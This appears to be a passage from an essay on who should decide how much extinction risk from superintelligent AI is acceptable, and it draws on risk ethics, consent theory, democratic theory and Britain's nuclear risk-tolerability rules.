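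This scheme resembles the division of labour in the four-step argument, and it works best when the means raise no moral questions. Suppose citizens decide that they want new medicines from AI with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. Experts find two ways to meet that limit. Governments could closely monitor everyone who uses large amounts of computing power, or developers could wait ten years, during which many patients would die. Choosing between these plans means weighing privacy against lives, and the citizens never said how to do that. Once they hear what meeting their limit would involve, they may also want to change it.

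The physicist Harvey Brooks concluded that nobody can cleanly separate the technical part of such disputes from the moral part. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* contrasts this view with the proposal for a "science court", in which scientists would rule on the facts alone. Brooks wanted experts and laypeople to stay in continuous discussion, so that the experts would hear what society valued while they worked. He thought referendums unsuitable and preferred lay juries or citizens' commissions. But he would consult the public only when "appeal from the experts becomes necessary".

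Someone has to decide when that is. If experts decide, they can treat the choice between monitoring and delay as a technical detail, and citizens may never learn there was a choice. Christiano's scheme can still work if citizens, or people working for them, can see which options the experts rejected and demand a say.

### The case for letting specialists decide

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court a year later, used a lawsuit over a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire as an example in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). Several companies had already cleaned up most of the dump, and the last of them was fighting an order to spend about $9.3 million on the rest. The extra work would raise the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

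Breyer blamed a circle in which a frightened public presses legislators to pass rigid laws, regulators add cautious assumptions wherever the science is uncertain, and the resulting publicity frightens the public further. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, partly protected from political pressure, compare risks across the whole government and move resources to where they would save more lives.

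The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar case in *Risk and Reason* (2002). People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples of it, and when an outcome is frightening enough, they pay little attention to how unlikely it is. Sunstein recommends cost-benefit analysis as a corrective because it forces officials to consider the size of a risk and what they give up by reducing it.

The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi called the whole American system for managing risk deeply flawed. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) states that heart disease, smoking and obesity pose risks at least a hundred times greater than those from hurricanes, plane crashes and nuclear power. Zeckhauser and Viscusi want governments to spend their money wherever it saves the most lives. If a country spends $50 million preventing one death from radiation when the same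 money would prevent 50 deaths from heart disease, 49 more people die. Those people had no more say in how the money was spent than the public has in an AI company's decisions.

The philosopher Jason Brennan adds an argument from justice. A jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence wrongs the defendant even if the verdict is correct, because nobody should lose their liberty through an incompetent decision. Brennan thinks elections can wrong people in the same way. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he concludes that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, because epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage.

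Brennan also has an answer to Estlund. He claims only that incompetence can take away the right to rule, so he doesn't need to show that knowledge confers it. If voters accepted a 10% chance of extinction because they had confused it with a 10% chance of losing their jobs, it would be hard to tell those who voted against the risk that they should respect the result.

### Mistakes about facts and disagreements about values

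Much of this case concerns people who have the facts wrong, and step 3 gives them no support. Under step 3, experts have no authority over values, but a person who thinks that nuclear power kills more people than heart disease has made a factual mistake. One rough way to tell a mistake from a disagreement about values is to give people the correct figures, make sure they understand them, and see whether they change their minds.

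Linnerooth-Buyer describes three risks that show what can remain to be decided even when everyone has the same figures. Each threatens a group of 1,000 people. In the first, each person independently faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. In the second, there is a 10% chance that everyone will face a 1 in 100 chance of death, and otherwise they are safe. In the third, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 die together.

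| Risk | Each person's chance of death | Expected deaths | Chance that anybody dies | Average deaths if anybody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate risks | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| Shared chance of danger | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Everyone or nobody | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

An official who wants only to save as many lives as possible would treat all three risks alike. But someone could understand every number in the table and still most want to prevent the third, because it would destroy the whole group. Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes a dislike of large death tolls from a dislike of sharing one fate, where a single coin toss decides for everyone and nobody can do anything about it. Economists have often called the dislike of a shared fate irrational, but she thinks it may be easier to defend morally than the dislike of large death tolls, which seems to imply that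 a life counts for more if other people die at the same time. Extinction caused by AI would be an extreme case of the third risk.

So the spending on Breyer's swamp and the public's fear of catastrophe call for different responses. It is hard to think of any values that would justify spending $9.3 million to protect children who weren't there, and a group of civil servants could prevent that kind of waste without making moral judgments on the public's behalf. If the same group moved money from preventing nuclear accidents to preventing heart attacks, it might be correcting a mistake, or it might be overruling people who understood the risks and cared about something besides the death toll. Breyer's group would have only delegated power, so Dahl's objection to guardians doesn't apply to it. But if the group must decide how to weigh a shared catastrophe against scattered deaths, the public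 has at least some reason to want that decision back.

Brennan's argument about juries also concerns competence more than values. A jury can become competent by listening to the evidence, and so could a group of citizens who had time to learn about AI. His argument may rule out a hasty referendum, but it doesn't show that specialists should choose how much risk to take. The same argument also applies to specialists. The wording of the lung cancer choice swayed doctors as much as everyone else, and Dahl cites a similar experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which sophisticated respondents changed their answers as often as naive ones.

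The claim that some people have moral expertise contradicts step 3. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who is trained to reason carefully, understands moral concepts and has time to think about them is more likely than other people to reach a sound moral conclusion. This is plausible, but the evidence is discouraging. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected philosophers' judgments roughly as much as other people's.

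Even if moral experts exist, they are hard to identify. A weather forecaster can point to past forecasts, but there is no agreed record of correct moral judgments to check a philosopher against. Careful moral thinkers disagree about extinction, and the limits on acceptable risk that Bostrom and Kent calculated differ by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Moral expertise would also be a reason to listen to philosophers rather than to the engineers and economists who estimate AI risk, because knowing how often a safety test fails is a different skill.

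### Letting citizens supply the weights

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can reply that specialists don't need to impose their own values. Analysts find out how much people would pay to reduce a risk, and use the answers to decide what matters. On this view, experts only do arithmetic with values that citizens supply, as the division of labour requires.

Linnerooth-Buyer shows that supporters cannot combine this reply with a rule that governments should save the most lives. If people would pay more to prevent a shared disaster than to prevent scattered deaths, an analysis based on what they would pay must favour preventing the disaster. The two approaches agree only if people care only about their chance of survival. Specialists who assume this instead of using citizens' actual preferences are applying their own values.

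Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied the method to extreme risks in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). Many advocates of preventing extinction are longtermists, who give great weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley point out that this reasoning could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today that voters would not accept. They argue that even a government that counts only what its own citizens would pay should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, removing a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 trillion.

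This is good evidence that concern about catastrophe doesn't depend on unusual moral views. It also answers part of the complaint about inconsistent priorities, because it suggests that governments may be doing too little about some unlikely disasters, whereas Breyer and Sunstein mostly worried that they were doing too much.

But the same arithmetic can justify taking a risk. If avoiding a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is worth $10,000 to each American, an AI system that carried that chance of killing everyone would pass the test once it brought each of them more than $10,000 in benefits. People might pay $10,000 to avoid that risk and still refuse $10,000 to accept it. Linnerooth-Buyer notes that the gap between what people would pay to avoid a risk and what they would accept to take it probably widens as the risk grows. A person facing certain death can pay only as much as they own, but most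 people would not accept any sum to die.

Analysts therefore have to decide whether people should pay for safety or be paid for being in danger. That depends on whether AI companies have a right to impose the risk, which nobody can learn by asking people how much they would pay. Using willingness to pay also gives more influence to people with more money, and counting only Americans leaves out most of the people who would die. A government can learn something about what its citizens value from their willingness to pay, but officials who rely on this measure have already made several of the decisions that step 3 reserves for the public.

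### Whose values would specialists use?

If specialists chose the acceptable level of risk, their own moral views would matter a great deal. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, claims that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians judge outcomes by total well-being, so they may not care whether it belongs to humans or machines.

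Such a view could affect a decision. Suppose specialists agree that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, and that in four out of five such cases the AIs would go on to live happily. Someone who wants humanity to survive would count the whole 10% as catastrophe. A utilitarian who thought that happy AIs made up for the loss might count only the remaining 2%. If the company's limit were a 5% chance of catastrophe, the first person would stop and the second would continue.

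Participants in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, replied that Hendrycks had misjudged effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and includes many utilitarians. One participant described the movement as almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. Utilitarians can also have their own reasons to keep humans in control. They may doubt that AIs can feel anything, or expect that AIs would suffer. And the goals of an AI that escaped human control might not include anyone's well-being.

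Another forum post, *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, argues that a consistent utilitarian has no basic preference for humans over AIs, which is what worries Hendrycks. But it also argues that effective altruists who want to delay AI usually assume that human survival matters in itself. If so, many of them are less consistently utilitarian than he fears.

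Hendrycks's own moral theory, which he calls Eigenism, holds that people should care more about others who are more similar to them. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* criticises the theory, and a participant in the forum discussion asked whether it would justify sexism or racism, though Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. So a company run by Eigenists would also be acting on values that many people reject. The problem Hendrycks raises occurs whenever a few people's contested moral views determine the risk for everyone else, even if utilitarianism is true.

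Who decides would matter less if AI developers were morally typical of the people they affect. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes them as a small and very similar group. Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, told an interviewer that AI would leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and that people should be angry with him and other developers. He wasn't worried about meeting these people, saying, "We live in a bubble." One interview is weak evidence about a whole industry, but it shows a specialist predicting an outcome for other people without needing their agreement.

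Researchers who study extinction have faced similar criticism. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) called for the field to make room for a wider range of values and methods. A later version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. Its supporters combine utilitarianism and longtermism with transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people move beyond ordinary human limits. They define an existential catastrophe as the loss of a vast amount of future value. On that definition, a world in which humanity lived comfortably for a million years but never developed advanced technology could count as a catastrophe.

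Cremer and Kemp argue that most people don't share these values, and that the approach suits elites who are adding to the danger. They also point out that much of the field's money came from a few donors. They report that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk.

One reply is that people with many different moral views want to prevent extinction, so the field's priorities may not depend much on its philosophy. Shulman and Thornley's calculation supports this, at least for spending on prevention. The reply is less reassuring about how much risk to accept in order to reach a technological future, because people who think missing that future would itself be a catastrophe have a reason to accept more risk.

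Another reply is that unpopular values can be right. A participant in the forum discussion of Hendrycks pointed out that impartial utilitarianism would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked. The example is a good reason to let minorities argue for their views, but it hardly supports letting a small group of specialists decide for everyone else, because the slave owners were wrong partly in deciding the fate of people who had no say.

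### What makes the majority boss?

If these replies succeed, specialists cannot claim the decision merely because they know the odds, or even because they have the right values. But that doesn't yet give the decision to anyone else. Caplan pressed this point against Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), writing that "because I know best" seems a much better reason for having power than "because there are more of us". Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would. He thinks some bosses can be legitimate, but that they have to show why.

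Majority rule may have trouble passing Estlund's own test, because a reasonable person could reject letting 51% of voters expose the other 49% to a chance of extinction, just as they could reject rule by economists. Estlund would answer that democracy does better than chance and is more widely acceptable than its rivals. Caplan suspected that this came close to assuming that democracy is right in order to defend it. Estlund's answer is also easier to accept for taxes, which a later majority can change, than for a decision that might leave no one alive to reverse it.

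It is also unclear which majority should decide. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no country can govern nuclear weapons democratically on its own, because the weapons could kill people abroad, who have no vote. The same is true of superintelligence. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to accept a 2% chance of extinction would impose that chance on the other 96%.

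## Consent, dissent and the people who would be exposed

Under step 4 of the argument, the people exposed to a risk should decide whether it is taken, because they are the ones who would suffer the harm. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates this with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family will refuse, but the driver at least asked. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked very few people, perhaps none, for permission to risk their lives.

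Asking one family in a car for consent is easy, but it is much less clear what asking eight billion people would involve, or what should happen if some of them refuse.

### Taking a risk and imposing one

A driver who jumped the bridge alone would be foolish but would not wrong any passengers. Standard risk analysis has trouble explaining why having passengers makes a moral difference. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, a rule that maximises expected benefit makes no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger and exposing somebody else to it for the same purpose.

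The philosopher Judith Thomson studied "pure" cases, in which someone imposes a risk and no harm follows. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, but the chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that the act still has the marks of a rights violation. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could punish it. The obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed.

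Consent can remove the objection to exposing someone to a risk. MacLean (2012) observes in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* that consent distinguishes employment from servitude, and life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a case in which respecting one person's rights would mean more expected deaths. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing it would kill ten people on average, compared with 0.9 if the repairman goes in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair and would infringe his rights. If he volunteered, that reason would disappear,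 although the odds would be the same.

### The paralysis problem

If everyone has a right not to be put at risk, and only consent can waive it, ordinary life becomes impossible. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there. A power station that supplied a million homes would need permission from everybody who breathed its smoke, and one refusal would close it. Hansson describes the result as a society of stalemates, in which people block one another by claiming their rights. Smith points out that even making toast is a problem, because the toaster has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour.

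One response is that the right covers only risks above some threshold. Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, the theory sets no minimum size of harm, and it is hard to see what basis it would have for setting a minimum probability.

Thresholds also give strange results. Smith imagines a limit of 1 in 500,000 and a man who picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. If each has six chambers, firing it at a sleeping stranger carries a 1 in 600,000 chance of death. That is within the limit, but a bystander could still rightly knock the gun out of his hand. In another example, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, dumping toxic waste in a pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, while dumping it in a river would give each of a million people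 a 1 in a million chance. A limit between those two figures would forbid the pond and permit the river, even though the river carries about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

Nozick suggested that driving and mining differ from Russian roulette because they are valuable to society and a normal part of life. Smith is not convinced, since making toast would be just as innocent if few people owned a toaster. McCarthy thinks the difference lies in what the person intends. But if a man with a broken toaster fired one of the 100,000 revolvers at a stranger in exchange for toast, he would want only the toast, and his act would still be outrageous, because being willing to endanger a stranger for something so trivial is nearly as bad as wanting to.

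Another approach is to permit useful risks but require compensation for the harm they cause, roughly as compulsory car insurance does. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers this alongside thresholds. Endörfer argues that compensation will probably be a very important part of any compromise, because banning highly beneficial activities would mean losing very large benefits.

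Nobody can be compensated after extinction, but a limit on the risk to each person would at least rule out a chance as high as Hubinger's 10%, which is far above any limit that anyone proposes. The limits Hansson finds most common are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction might therefore be allowed, although Häggström calculates that it would mean 8,000 expected deaths.

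### Substitutes for actual consent

Governments approve power stations without asking everyone, so perhaps something weaker than actual consent can justify a risk. *Risk and Consent* (MacLean, 1982) argues that consent is the most promising justification for centralised decisions that impose risks, but that nobody can obtain actual consent from large numbers of people. MacLean describes three models of consent. Each successive model could justify more decisions but is more controversial.

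People give implied consent when their behaviour shows that they accept a risk. A climber who clips into a rope has accepted some danger without signing anything. But implied consent requires a reasonable way to avoid the risk, so the child who grew up beside the factory in Fischhoff's example had not consented to its fumes. Nobody could avoid the risk from superintelligence by moving away, and a person who has never used a chatbot would be in as much danger as someone who uses one every day.

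Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if someone could ask them. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient may rely on it. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends it by distinguishing two things people want from autonomy: a life that fits their own values and the final say over that life. Treating unconscious patients as they would have wished respects their values, even though they have no say. But the people whom AI might kill can answer for themselves, so acting on a guess about their answer denies them the final say for no good reason.

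It is also unclear what they would answer. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing rules for society without knowing their own position in it. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst outcome, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their average prospects. On Bostrom's figures, someone who maximised expected years of life might accept a very high chance of extinction, while someone who mainly feared the worst outcome might accept almost none. Hansson concludes that hypothetical consent settles nothing until someone can show that people with such different attitudes to risk would agree.

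### Hansson's fair system

In his own solution, Hansson starts from the individual's right not to be exposed to risk and asks when it can be overridden. It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because a factory could then poison its neighbours for the profit of people elsewhere. But requiring every risk to benefit each person exposed to it would be too strict. A pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving, so traffic would again have to stop.

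Reciprocity justifies the risks of traffic because people let others drive in exchange for being allowed to drive themselves. But many fair exchanges involve different risks. Hansson describes two factories, each of which pollutes the air of people who don't use its product but do use the other factory's. Both groups can benefit overall, so the requirement should be that the whole system of risk-taking benefits each person. Such a system could still be inequitable. If one class did all the dangerous work and lived only slightly better than it would have alone, everybody would benefit, but most of the benefit would go to the other class. Hansson therefore requires "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" means each person exposed.

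Driving can pass this test, at least where the roads serve everyone. AI development looks much less reciprocal, because a few companies impose the risk on everybody else. Still, the test does not rule out superintelligence in principle. Extinction would threaten everyone alike, and a project that gave each person a large, fair share of the benefits might be worth the risk to all of them. The test also suits an irreversible, universal harm better than compensation does, because it is based on people's prospects beforehand and doesn't depend on paying them after a disaster.

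Judging the whole system also accounts for risks that add up. Häggström warns against applying a limit such as 2% separately to each new AI model. After 35 releases at that level of risk, humanity would probably be extinct.

The rule has two weaknesses when the harm is extinction. First, people who lose from one risk can ordinarily gain from others, but nobody can do so after extinction. Hansson makes a similar objection to expected-utility calculations, that no number of good decisions can average out a nuclear war. Second, someone has to judge what is to each person's advantage. A woman who thinks a life is complete at 70 may see little advantage in living for centuries. Officials who decide that she would benefit have considered her interests without asking her opinion.

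### What a majority can authorise

A vote lets people judge their own advantage. Häggström favors voting partly because individual consent doesn't work for large projects. If everyone had a veto, no such project could go ahead. Hansson has argued that anything less shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström still thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent", and he wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and the voters understand it. In a later reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

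Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, points out that patients rarely dispute the aim of medicine, so a doctor can ask them about a treatment without first defending that aim. People often do dispute the aim of a technology. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for instance, called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to medicine, but has to give each individual less decisive authority. On this view, asking the public only whether superintelligence is safe enough would skip the earlier question of whether they want it at all.

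People who lose a vote have not consented. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers the related problem of who should choose the values that AI systems follow. It argues that anyone who defends democracy as a way to prevent illegitimate coercion has to show that AI systems can coerce people through the rules they follow, that such coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure can justify it, and that rule by those who know best cannot.

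The third claim is hardest to apply to extinction, because the people who lost the vote might never get another. A large majority would leave fewer people exposed against their will, and holding a new vote before each irreversible step would preserve some of the chance to try again. Neither would let dissenters avoid the risk, so majority rule can be defended here as a fair way to make one decision for everyone, but not as a form of consent.

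### Who counts as the public

*The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the principle that people affected by public decisions should have input into them. A risk of extinction affects everyone alive, so the principle would give everyone a say. A national government could take foreign lives into account without giving foreigners a vote, which would be better than ignoring them. But officials would then be judging foreigners' interests for them, like the official who calculated the woman's advantage for her.

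A worldwide vote would have problems. About half of humanity lives in seven countries, so a bare majority could come from very few places, and many governments don't allow free votes. More than a quarter of people are children. A global assembly of randomly chosen members, which some people have proposed, would avoid some of these difficulties, but its members would still decide for billions of others.

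Future people cannot vote, and whether this matters depends partly on the kind of catastrophe. If AI killed everyone, later generations would never exist, and on a person-affecting view nobody would have wronged them. If AI instead took permanent control and left humanity alive, later generations would live with the result, so even someone who holds a person-affecting view would have reason to worry about how the present generation treats them. Future people might also be grateful for an AI that went well, so their representative would not necessarily vote against taking the risk.

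*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts consider the public highly vulnerable to AI risks but assign more responsibility for addressing them to developers and governments. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. On a five-point scale, they typically rated the vulnerability of AI users and affected members of the public at 4 or 5, but the affected public's responsibility for addressing the risks at only 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility.

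Saeri and colleagues describe the mismatch as moral hazard, in which those who could prevent a harm would not bear most of it. They note that aviation and medicines have the same problem, but regulation and liability make manufacturers in those industries take the danger seriously, while comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. That definition concerns who should reduce a risk, not who may accept it, so the study doesn't show that the public should decide. One expert argued that holding affected people responsible would misplace accountability because they have so little power over the risk, but this is compatible with giving them more power. The mismatch is smaller for extinction, which would kill developers along with everyone else. But developers stand to gain much more money and status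 if things go well, so even when they share the danger, they have more reason than other people to accept it.

### The deaths that refusal would allow

Bostrom argues that no option is free of risk, including refusal, which the discussion so far has treated as putting nobody at risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths and protect humanity from other catastrophes. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

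Delay is also hard to justify under a theory based on consent. A 75-year-old with cancer, for example, never agreed to wait ten years for safer AI. Whether a vote favored waiting or launching, it would impose the resulting risk on everyone who wanted the other option. A rule that required a two-thirds majority to launch, but not to refuse, would assume that refusal needs less justification, and if people die either way, the rule's supporters have to explain why it does.

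Dissenters can appeal to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients who will otherwise die. Similarly, a company whose AI system killed everyone would have killed them, whereas a company that never built the system would have let some people die of disease. A dying patient may be entitled to try an untested drug, but not to put it in the town's water supply. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery has the same difficulty, because the risk would fall on eight billion people rather than on a single patient.

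This reply is weaker for governments than for companies. A government that bans superintelligence stops others from attempting a rescue, which is more like turning back an ambulance than declining to help. Defenders of a ban could answer that the police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, but that depends on the size of the crowd, the speed of the ambulance and how ill the patient is. Many utilitarians reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and people who accept it usually think a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The distinction therefore means that those who would launch have more to justify, but it doesn't determine how much risk is too much.

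Refusing superintelligence is also easier to reverse than launching it. A public that refuses this year can accept next year, but nobody can undo a launch that has killed everyone. Later acceptance would still come too late for people who die during the wait, and refusal could harden into a permanent ban that later voters found difficult to lift.

The public can also choose to delay superintelligence. Even Bostrom's model favours delay while safety research is reducing the risk quickly enough. Delay is easier to justify if we count deaths instead of years of life. Each year 62 million people die, about 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

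Bostrom is therefore right that the status quo should not win by default. The replies give good reason to wait while waiting makes superintelligence safer, but not to refuse it forever however low the risk. His objection doesn't weaken the public's claim to decide, though, and may strengthen it. Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. If no option is neutral, whoever decides is imposing something on everyone else and cannot claim merely to be leaving them alone.

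### If another country goes ahead

If a country's public refuses superintelligence, a rival country might still build it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, says the world might still be at risk if one country regulates dangerous AI and others do not. The people who refused would then face much the same danger, and might have less influence over the result.

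Refusal could even increase the danger. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the more careful country dropped out, the chance might fall to 8% because the other no longer had to hurry, or rise to 12% because the less careful country was certain to finish first. Voters would need to know which is more likely, and whether a treaty could reduce the danger further.

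Whether other developers would take the risk anyway affects what the public should choose, but not its right to choose. Suppose a man is about to play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, and a second gunman is waiting at the door. The second gunman makes the stranger more likely to die, but that doesn't entitle the first man to shoot. If the first man could make the stranger safer by taking part, he should wake the stranger and ask for consent.

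Developers in both countries can also make the same excuse about each other. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the losses while everyone shares the added safety. Both publics might prefer stopping together to racing, even if neither wanted to stop alone. Each could vote for its country to stop if its rivals also stopped and allowed inspectors to check. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that countries have an international obligation to regulate AI, and that existing rules deal only with narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety.

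A public's refusal could matter even if it stopped nobody. If a public voted against taking a 10% chance of extinction and another country took that chance anyway, the public would have a legitimate complaint against that country, because its government would be risking the lives of people who had explicitly said no. The public could hardly complain if it had voted to accept the same chance itself.

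## How law and regulators divide the two tasks

Governments have set acceptable levels of industrial risk for decades, almost always without holding a public vote or asking each person exposed. Typically, a legislature passes a law in general terms, an agency turns it into a number, and judges review the agency's reasoning. The best-documented cases concern nuclear power, toxic chemicals and food. In most of them, officials openly said they were making a value judgment and explained how they reached it.

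### Tolerable risk in Britain

In the early 1980s, Britain's state electricity company wanted to build the country's first pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held a public inquiry that sat for 340 days. In his January 1987 report, he asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

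This debate came too late for the decision on Sizewell. In January 1987, the MP Simon Hughes asked whether the consultation could take place before Parliament debated Layfield's report, according to Hansard (1987), the record of Parliament's proceedings. The government approved the power station in March. In December, HSE was still planning to publish its discussion document in the new year (Hansard, 1987).

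HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comments and another inquiry. HSE acknowledged that many experts thought ordinary people could not understand the numbers, or only wanted to hear that there was no risk. But it said that judgments about tolerability were "not matters for experts alone" and that the people who bore the risks were entitled to the best technical advice. It also distinguished accepting a risk, which means being prepared to take it more or less as it is, from tolerating it, which means living with it for its benefits while expecting somebody to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

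Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands. A plant must not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, whatever it costs the owner to comply. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Below about 1 in a million, a risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not ask for further improvements that cost money. Between these levels, owners must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means they must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

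Suppose 1,000 people live beside a chemical plant that will run for 40 years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by it. On average, the plant will kill four of them. A new containment system would cut each person's annual risk to 1 in 1,000,000 and the expected deaths to 0.04. If analysts value each death avoided at £2 million, the system is worth about £8 million. If it cost £50 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

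Under ALARP, the owner might still have to buy the measure. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the prime minister, explains that a nuclear owner at the upper limit of risk can refuse a measure only if it costs at least ten times its benefit. The plant's owner would therefore have to pay up to about £80 million. Once the risk was 1 in 1 million, a further measure that cut it to 1 in 10 million would save only 0.036 lives over 40 years, worth £72,000, and HSE would not insist on it.

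Engineers can supply the death rates and the price of the containment system, but the £2 million, the factor of ten and the limits are value judgments. HSE derived its limits mostly from risks that people already ran. It found that 1 in 1,000 per year was about the most that large groups of workers, such as coal-face miners, ordinarily accepted. It then decided that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, and observed that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. This method, known as bootstrapping, treats the risks people have tolerated as acceptable, but a miner may have taken the job because there was no other work in the valley. The accident statistics also don't show that the public deserves ten times as much protection as miners rather than a hundred times as much.

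Public inquiries had some influence on the numbers. At the inquiry into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point, the inspector, Michael Barnes, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year on the risk to any member of the public. HSE kept its general limit for industry but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, one it thought builders could broadly achieve.

HSE found it much harder to set a limit for accidents that could kill hundreds of people. It looked for precedents at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where safety improvements had cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 per year. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident every 10,000 years across a national programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had stopped trying to set a limit for a whole programme, partly because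 nobody knew how safe future designs would be and partly because the limit depended on how much society valued nuclear power. It left that question to "Parliament and the public".

### Who should define "tolerable"?

Fingleton, an economist, concluded in 2025 that the government had never properly considered how much risk from the nuclear industry is tolerable. Regulators had therefore been deciding this themselves. Fingleton wanted ministers to decide instead, because "it is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks".

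One of Fingleton's examples is a radiation target set by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees nuclear safety. ONR still applies the tolerability framework, through guidance HSE published in 2001. The target is based on the risk that the framework treats as broadly acceptable, one in a million per year. The standard model of radiation assumes that each sievert of exposure adds 5% to a person's risk of death, so dividing one in a million by 5% gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts per year for people living near a site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts per year from all sources. Fingleton considers the target far too strict and says it raises the cost of nuclear power without making anyone meaningfully safer.

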